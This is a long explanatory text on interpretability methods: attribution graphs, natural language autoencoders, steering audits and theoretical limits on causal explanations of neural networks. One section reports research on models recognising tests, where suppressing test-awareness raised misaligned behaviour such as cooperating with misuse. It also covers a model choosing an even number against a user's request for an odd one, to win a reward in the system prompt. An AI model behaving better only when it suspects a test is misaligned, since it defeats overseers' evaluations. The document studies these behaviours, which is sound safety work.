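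## Attribution in production models

The models with known circuits are small ones that researchers trained to have those circuits. A large commercial model such as Claude has no known set of circuits to check attributions against, so its developers read the activations to form a hypothesis and then intervene to test it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks released with it, Anthropic lists attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) among the tools it tried.

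### Attribution graphs step by step

An attribution graph traces one output on one prompt back through the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The procedure runs as follows:

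1. Replace the MLP blocks. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparsely active features that together reproduce what the MLP blocks write. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which 235 were active at an average token.
2. Make the copy match the model on this prompt. Researchers freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values from the original run. They also add back the part of each MLP output that the features missed, which appears in the graph as an "error node".
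3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Prune the graph to the most influential features, and group those with similar roles under labels such as "Texas".
5. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the paths between two features are linear, so the contributions are simple products:

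contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If one feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −⅓, they contribute 2 and −1 to the target feature, which fires if the total of 1 exceeds its threshold. Each contribution is measured relative to a reference activation of zero, meaning the feature is switched off.

For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the contributions and scale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If the matrix *A* holds the results, the influence over routes of every length is

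A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by a fifth. The influence calculation ignores signs, so two routes that cancel each other out both count as influential.

Training the transcoder and building the graph require only the original model's weights and recorded activations. The contributions in the graph have a causal meaning only for the copy. The original might reach "Austin" in another way, so the evidence about its mechanism is observational until researchers intervene in the original model.

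### What the replacement misses

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a copy of an 18-layer research model without adding back the errors. Its next-token prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded prompts on which the original predicted the next token with more than 80% confidence. The features' average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku.

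Adding the errors back makes the copy's output match the original's exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence for the graph. A more useful measure is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes, which have no inputs. In one example, this share was 61%, compared with 37% when each feature could write to only one layer.

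Sometimes the errors hide the whole explanation. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Lindsey and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published examples as successes.

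### Testing a graph in the original model

The graph for the Dallas prompt had one route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another that went more directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues settled on their feature labels and groups before testing them. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer.

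Other tests matched the graph less closely. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

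In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects on later features. They also made the same changes to the copy and the original model. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs predict nearby effects better than distant ones.

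The design of these interventions guarantees some of the agreement between their results and the graph. Researchers freeze attention and hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so a feature's direct effect on another feature in that range has to match the graph. Effects beyond that layer can differ from the graph's predictions, so they provide the real test, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's output.

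The size of the intervention matters too. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers commonly set them to the negative of their original value or lower. Transcoder features can't have negative activations, so no prompt would produce these values. The researchers also tended to report the range of layers with the largest effect. Such a test can show that a group of features can change the answer in the expected direction, but it overstates how much those features contribute in an ordinary run.

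Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the Haiku experiments because the company hasn't released the model's weights. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, so outsiders can try it on those.

### The July 2025 attention update

A graph with frozen attention can't explain why a head attended to a particular word. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph linked the first "Sally" to the output but didn't show why heads attended to that word.

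Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting each attention score into pairs of features. Before the softmax, a head's score is approximately

score ≈ Σ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · W vⱼ)

Here *i* indexes features at the position that attends, and *j* indexes features at the position it attends to. Each feature has an activation *a* and a direction *v*, and *W* combines the head's query and key matrices. The exact sum also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors. The update separately records how much each head contributes to each link in the graph.

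For the second "Aunt", the important heads seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads read at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to remove it for roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze attention in the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

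The update also reported that, when the model was asked whether a banana was a given colour, some heads attended to "banana" if the colour fitted and others if it clashed. When the question was whether a banana is yellow, replacing "yellow" with "red" in what these heads read was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had guessed that the model might work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

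To separate the heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so contributions through MLP blocks were no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt studied. How much attention a position receives also depends on the scores of other positions. The method can explain why "Sally" got a high score, but finding out why other words scored lower still takes manual inspection.

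### Turning an activation into text and back

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train two copies of a model to translate activations into text and back. One copy receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, cut off at the layer under study, is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

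The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

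The descriptions contained many false statements about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

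The evidence is mixed on whether the training rewards truth. On tests where the researchers knew what information an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one classification test). But *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that training lowered the share of plausible descriptions from 21% to 7.6% when the autoencoders started out with plausible ones, and raised it only from 0.08% to 0.7% when they started out with implausible ones. If this holds in larger models, whether the text stays sensible depends largely on the initial summaries.

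### Why good reconstruction doesn't show use

A description may be true but concern information that the model never uses. For example, an autoencoder could perfectly describe the unused activation in the tiny network from earlier. The FVE also measures only variance, not effects on the model's output. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A description that recovers only the first number has an FVE of 0.99, even though that number has no effect on the output.

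Munigety ablated fifteen name-selective features in GPT-2 small. Together, these features explained 31% of the variance in the model's activations, but removing them rarely changed its answer.

To test whether a model uses the information in a description of its activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description, rebuild activations from the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the model's activation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. When they changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and added the resulting difference, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. However, the edit might only have promoted the word "mouse".

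A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty. The resulting direction produced more odd answers than a random vector did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The description therefore contained information about the reward that could affect the choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the setup didn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public interface.

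During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic combined this method with attribution graphs. A rigged tool had returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" already active while the model read the question. The two methods make different errors, so their agreement is useful, but neither changed the original model's activations. A further intervention would be needed to test whether suppressing the early answer makes the model report 492.

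### Reading whether a model treats a prompt as a test

In the same audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the model could tell that it was being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript as test-aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Among 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, they flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

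They then steered the model with directions from the audit, which they computed by subtracting activations on a matched control prompt from activations on a prompt saying that the model was being tested. Adding the directions increased the number of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them reduced it. Part of this result is unsurprising, because they steered at every layer, including the one that the autoencoder reads. The model also wrote less often about being tested, which is better evidence that steering affected later computation.

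### Suppressing the sign of a test

Anthropic has used steering of this kind in several audits to see whether behaviour changes. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the results. SAE features related to evaluations had become more active during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers steered along these features and along directions from contrasting prompts, such as statements that a scenario was fictional or real. The model mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* gives the rise as 0% to 8%.

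Later audits found a change in the same direction. According to *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, suppressing test-awareness directions in Opus 4.6 increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse and harmful system prompts. Anthropic still judged Opus 4.6 to be well aligned, with an overall rate of misaligned behaviour comparable to its predecessor's. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the same intervention had a similar effect on Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (2026) Anthropic published in April. The effect was again strongest for misuse and harmful system prompts. This consistency makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

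In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that evaluation awareness had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects". It still considered the trend worth watching closely.

The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has more information on how often evaluation awareness occurs than on what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for this awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that a judge model found that the internal readings connect test awareness to a concrete choice. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour. The objection seems right, because a judge can connect a reading to a choice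 without anyone testing what happens when the reading changes.

### The control direction as a reference

A rise from 0% to 8% compares a steered model with an unsteered one. But steering also disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone might weaken its safety training. Researchers therefore steer by the same amount in a control direction and subtract the result:

specific effect = (rate after suppressing awareness) − (rate after the control change)

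Suppose the first rate is 8%. If a random control direction gives 1%, the specific effect is 7 percentage points. If the control direction instead separates formal from informal prompts and gives 6%, the specific effect is only 2 points. Both answers can be correct because the effect is relative to the control direction, just as the effect in a patching experiment is relative to the replacement activation.

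A random direction is an easy control to beat. In a 10,000-dimensional residual stream, it typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with any direction the model uses, so it barely changes most of what later layers read. Ameisen and colleagues note that random changes may fall into relatively inactive dimensions. Beating a random vector, as in the reward experiment, therefore shows that the chosen direction is unusually influential, but not that its influence comes from the concept in its label.

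Control directions built from other pairs of prompts are a harder test, particularly if the prompts share the tone and subject of the originals. But if a control is so similar that it also carries information about whether a scenario is real, subtracting its effect removes part of the effect under study. The best evidence would come from several controls of equal size, with the results for each reported separately.

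Even a well-controlled increase does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* treats the 8% as a more accurate picture of Sonnet 4.5, but subtracting a direction may leave the model in a state that no real conversation produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote test questions to look like requests from real users. On all eleven evaluations they rewrote, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within noise. Measuring misaligned behaviour on such rewritten prompts would check the steering result without artificial activations, although the rewriting could change other things about the prompts besides the signs of a test.

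## Proofs about what each kind of evidence can establish

More experiments can settle some doubts about an attribution, but not all. Theorists have proved several limits that hold however many experiments researchers run. Each proof depends on assumptions, and these usually show which methods avoid the limit.

### Several networks behind the same recordings

In the tiny network used earlier to show how probes can mislead, *a* and *b* both equal the input *c*, and the output is *y* = 3*b*. Someone with only recordings of *a*, *b* and *y* couldn't tell this network from two others.

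| Rule for the output | Output when *c* = 1 | Output when *c* = 1 and someone sets *a* to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| *y* = 3*b* | 3 | 3 |
| *y* = 3*a* | 3 | −3 |
| *y* = *a* + 2*b* | 3 | 1 |

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every causal model, there are others that produce the same observations but respond differently to interventions. The proof assumes that observations are the only evidence. Researchers who study a transformer can also read its weights and change its activations, so the theorem limits only what they can conclude from recordings.

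Joshi and colleagues use three terms from causal inference to describe such limits. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly, such as the effect of setting *a* to −1. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that we can't distinguish using the available evidence, such as the three rules in the table. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and different values in different classes, so we could determine which class is correct if we knew its value.

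From recordings alone, we can identify how *y* depends on *c*, because *y* equals 3*c* under all three rules. But we can't identify the effect of setting *a* to −1 when *c* = 1, which could be 0, 6 or 2 depending on the rule.

### What interventions leave open

Setting *a* to −1 once is enough to distinguish the three rules. But the results of interventions can also fit several explanations, for instance when backup components could produce the same output.

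Establishing what an activation represents can be even harder. Suppose that all the positive reviews in a dataset are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants. Patching an activation from one kind of review into the other changes both sentiment and topic, so the results fit either label. The researcher needs pairs of reviews that differ in sentiment but not topic, because more pairs of the original kind won't separate the two. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

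SAEs have a similar problem. Any reversible mixture of an autoencoder's features can reconstruct the activations equally well, given a suitable decoder. Requiring that only a few features be active at a time rules out many mixtures, but several sparse solutions may remain. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. They prove that it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic, for example, always change together in the data, the sparse shift autoencoder can't separate them.

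Some uses don't require identifying the features completely. According to Joshi and colleagues, a linear classifier works equally well after any reversible linear mixing of the features. Steering requires only the subspace that contains the concept, but editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual feature.

They also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

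### Attribution scores and small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the output. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over different combinations of the other features.

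The theorem concerns questions about small changes, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Take two models with one feature *h*, a base value of 1 and a reference value of 0:

Model A: f(h) = h

Model B: f(h) = 1.5h up to h = 0.8, then 2 − h

Both outputs are 0 at the reference and 1 at the base value, so both scores must be 1 by completeness. But raising *h* slightly above 1 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. Anyone who sees only the score must give the same answer for both models, and so will be wrong about one of them. Linearity extends this argument to models with many features.

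For any two local behaviours, Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test based on such scores satisfies

(chance of recognising the first) + (chance of recognising the second) ≤ 1

Guessing does equally well. Each chance is for the least favourable model with that behaviour. The proof assumes that the reference includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that, for any chosen behaviour within that neighbourhood, the possible models include one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Networks of reasonable size with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can meet this second condition.

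Trained networks may be much better behaved than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

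These experiments concerned input features. We can apply the same reasoning to an activation by treating it as the input to the later layers, but researchers usually want to know the effect of replacing it with its source value. In the example, that effect is 1 for both models, exactly equal to the score. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the good results of integrated gradients on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests the effect of swapping in source values.

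### Methods that escape

The theorem does not apply to the gradient when changes are small enough, because the gradient depends only on how the model behaves at the base value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which correctly predicts the direction of change in each. It is less reliable for large changes, as attribution patching's errors show.

Running the model repeatedly with different values also avoids this limitation, because it directly measures the behaviour in question. If a feature affects the output over at least a tenth of the range of interest, each randomly chosen value has at least a 10% chance of revealing the effect, and 22 values reveal it about 90% of the time (1 − 0.9²²). Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result of this kind for models with a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with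 the number of features that change together. For ten features, their example needs about 20,000 runs.

Activation patching also evaluates the model directly, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But a patch tests only one replacement value, so it doesn't show what happens at values between the original and the replacement.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies to feature rankings meant to hold across models. When two features are strongly correlated, one model may rely more on the first while an equally good model relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then reverse the two features between models, so it cannot also be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the pair unranked. This matters to someone who retrains a model and expects the same explanation, but there may be no conflict for a single fixed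 model.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers often want to know which algorithm a network implements, as well as which activations matter. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition of when an algorithm is a valid simplification of a network. It requires a map τ, which translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and a map ω, which translates interventions. For every intervention *i* that ω covers,

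τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm.

The earlier algorithm adds 1, 2 and 3 by first computing *S* = 1 + 2. Suppose a network stores 2*S* in one neuron and the third number in another, and outputs half the first neuron's value plus the second's. The map τ divides the first neuron's value by 2 to get *S*. If we set this neuron to 18, the network outputs 12, and so does the algorithm when we set *S* to 9. If the network instead stored 2*S* in a neuron that it never used, setting that neuron to 18 would leave the output at 6 and the abstraction would fail, even though a probe could still read *S*.

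In the simplest version, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and some neurons may be left over. A more general version first describes the activations in new coordinates, using any reversible map. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this with a rotation.

Real networks rarely fit an algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a distance between outcomes, how often to test each intervention, and whether to report an average or the worst case. These choices belong to the reference frame, since a network could do well on average but fail badly on one kind of intervention.

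### Any algorithm can fit any network

The definition doesn't limit how complicated the new coordinates can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, without such a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under these further assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of text.
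- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
- The algorithm's steps can be assigned to the network's layers in the right order.

The result covers interventions whose values come from runs on actual inputs, which are the ones researchers normally use.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct activation, so the map can identify the input and look up the values the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, it can translate the new values into an activation that produces the required answer. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer, because the map computes the algorithm.

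Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. On the two-name task, their algorithm had one hidden variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. They fitted nonlinear maps to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was near-perfect in untrained models of every size, although these models couldn't do the task. In the largest model, the most complex map scored near-perfectly throughout training, while the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

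Another experiment in the paper used a small network that had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. With linear maps, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, this pattern disappeared. The most complex map also scored over 80% on an untrained version of the network.

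### Restrict the map, or measure its complexity

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps and set out the case for linear ones. Much successful work on language models relies on linear maps, and information that a linear map can extract is probably easy for later layers to use. They knew of no causal variable that had been found to have a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks, so the restriction is an assumption about how models store information, and it could be false for a particular variable.

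Sutter and colleagues' results give linear maps some support. In the largest Pythia model, the linear score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did, and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. However, the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

The alternative is to allow more complex maps and weigh their accuracy against their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, and proposed control tasks and measures of probe complexity but did not agree on one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

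Testing the map on new inputs seems more promising. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps scored poorly on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that the learned map would work on other inputs. A high score on unseen names and a low score for the same kind of map on an untrained network would therefore be much better evidence than a high score alone. Passing both tests still wouldn't establish that the explanation is unique.

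### Counting the rival explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search for every explanation of certain kinds. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched in two ways:

1. They ran every possible circuit by itself, with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 gave the right answer on all the test data. Each circuit could be read as a system of logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.
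2. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The first total probably exaggerates the disagreement, because a circuit only had to give correct answers with everything outside it deleted, and adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another that passes. The second result is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms each passed a causal test perfectly.

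As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median from the second rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first search, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction levelled off after four gates.

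Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. They suggest using stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out, and checking explanations with several independent methods.

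### Queries and keys have no fixed coordinates

Some ambiguity comes directly from a transformer's architecture. An attention head compares a query vector *q* with a key vector *k* by taking their dot product. Multiply every query by an invertible matrix *M* and every key by the transpose of its inverse, written *M*⁻ᵀ. Then

(M q) · (M⁻ᵀ k) = qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ k = q · k

We can build *M* into the head's query and key weights, so the new model is an ordinary transformer with the same attention weights and outputs.

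For example, let *q* = (1, 2) and *k* = (3, 1), which gives a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If *M* adds the query's second number to its first, the new query is (3, 2), the new key is (3, −2), and the score is 9 − 4 = 5. The second coordinate now lowers the score instead of raising it, although the head's behaviour has not changed.

The choice of coordinates also affects patching. Suppose the source query is (1, 0) in both coordinate systems. Copying only its first coordinate changes nothing in the original model, because both queries have a 1 there. In the new model, it changes the query from (3, 2) to (1, 2) and the score from 5 to −1. Copying the whole query gives a score of 3 in both models.

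A claim about one raw coordinate of a query or key therefore depends on an arbitrary choice, but a claim about the attention score doesn't. The same applies to value vectors, because the output matrix can undo any invertible change to them. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys allow only some of these changes, because *M* has to be compatible with the rotations.

### Rescaling the residual stream by depth

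Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, a study that uses the Jacobian lens, describes a similar ambiguity in the size of the residual stream. For any positive numbers *a*_ℓ, one can build a network that computes the same function but whose stream after layer ℓ is *a*_ℓ times as large. This works because each block normalises the stream before reading it, which removes the scale. The average Jacobian *J*_ℓ then becomes

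new J_ℓ = (a_final / a_ℓ) × J_ℓ

Mazaheri doubled the stream in Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards. The logits changed by at most 0.000014, which is rounding error, but the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian at layer 19 doubled. It is therefore unsafe to compare the raw sizes of Jacobians between layers. The Jacobian lens's output is unaffected, because the changes to the stream and the Jacobian together only introduce an overall scale factor, which the final normalisation removes.

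The same reasoning applies to attribution scores. If rescaling multiplies an activation by some factor, it divides the gradient with respect to that activation by the same factor. Both therefore depend on the scaling, but their product in attribution patching doesn't.

The rescaled network needs a multiplier on the path that carries the stream past each block. Ordinary transformers lack this multiplier, so the rescaled network computes the same function with a slightly different architecture. The argument shows that what the model computes doesn't determine raw size, but size could still be informative when comparing models that share an architecture and training method.

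### When individual units do have a meaning

Neurons are less arbitrary than query coordinates because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Mixing two neurons before that step would generally change the result. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a stronger result about pairs of networks that solve the same task. Suppose that linear maps, with a constant added, can translate one network's activations into the other's at two neighbouring layers. Then every neuron that the task really uses in the first of those layers has a counterpart in the other network, apart from a possible change of scale. This gives

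share of neurons with a counterpart ≥ (fewest neurons the task requires) / (neurons in the layer)

If a task needs at least 80 useful neurons in a layer of 100, at least 80% of its neurons must have a counterpart in the other network. A ReLU neuron bends the output at the point where it switches on, and a linear map can't remove the bend, so the two networks must bend in the same places.

The proof covers simple layered networks, and the guarantee is strong only when the task needs nearly every neuron. Nobody has shown that a large language model meets this condition, and such models probably have a lot of spare capacity. The theorem still gives a reason training on hard tasks might make neurons useful units, as the recent work on neurons suggests.

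### Are causal variables subjective?

Even with the right coordinates, researchers still have to decide what counts as a variable, because causal methods work on variables that someone has already defined. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has made this point about whether obesity causes death. That question has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, since exercise and illness could both reduce it with very different effects on survival.

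The claim "This head makes the model truthful" is vague in the same way. Truthfulness could mean making accurate statements or making statements that match what the model internally represents as true, and a precise intervention on the head doesn't settle which is meant. On this view, every causal claim about a concept includes a human judgement that no theorem can remove, and Sutter and colleagues' result shows how little causal abstraction establishes without assumptions about representation. The sensible response is to define each variable in plain language, have people check examples by hand, and publish the procedure so that others can dispute it.

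The strongest objection to this view is that some variables are better than others for reasons that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "Crimson" is a poor choice of cause because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet, whereas "red" correctly predicts what happens when the colour changes. Identifiability can provide a similar check for learned features. If every solution that fits the data contains the same features, up to order and scale, those features don't depend on which solution the researcher found.

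Joshi and colleagues agree with subjectivists that language models come with no true list of concepts, and that what researchers can discover depends on how they can interact with a model. They disagree mostly about how much is left to researchers' judgment. Researchers choose the question and define its terms, but experiments can then show that a proposed variable is wrong.

### Is a useful explanation enough?

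A pragmatist might not mind that thousands of explanations fit. If they all let us predict and control the model's behaviour, there may be no practical reason to find out which one is true. There is a precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view that Neel Nanda and others put forward in 2025, which holds that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would show progress towards a goal they care about, and judge methods by the results. Judging methods this way has an advantage over using internal measures such as reconstruction error, which can look good even when an SAE has found nothing useful.

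Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Two explanations can predict the same behaviour on every test prompt but different behaviour after deployment, as with the toxicity and demographic-group explanations of the same refusals. Analysing which explanations remain possible could reveal that risk before deployment and show what data would distinguish between them.

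Harder and more varied tests would often reveal the problem too, without any theory of identifiability. Knowing the rival explanations still helps researchers choose which variations to test. If the rivals agree on every input and intervention that matters for a particular use, there is no need to choose between them.
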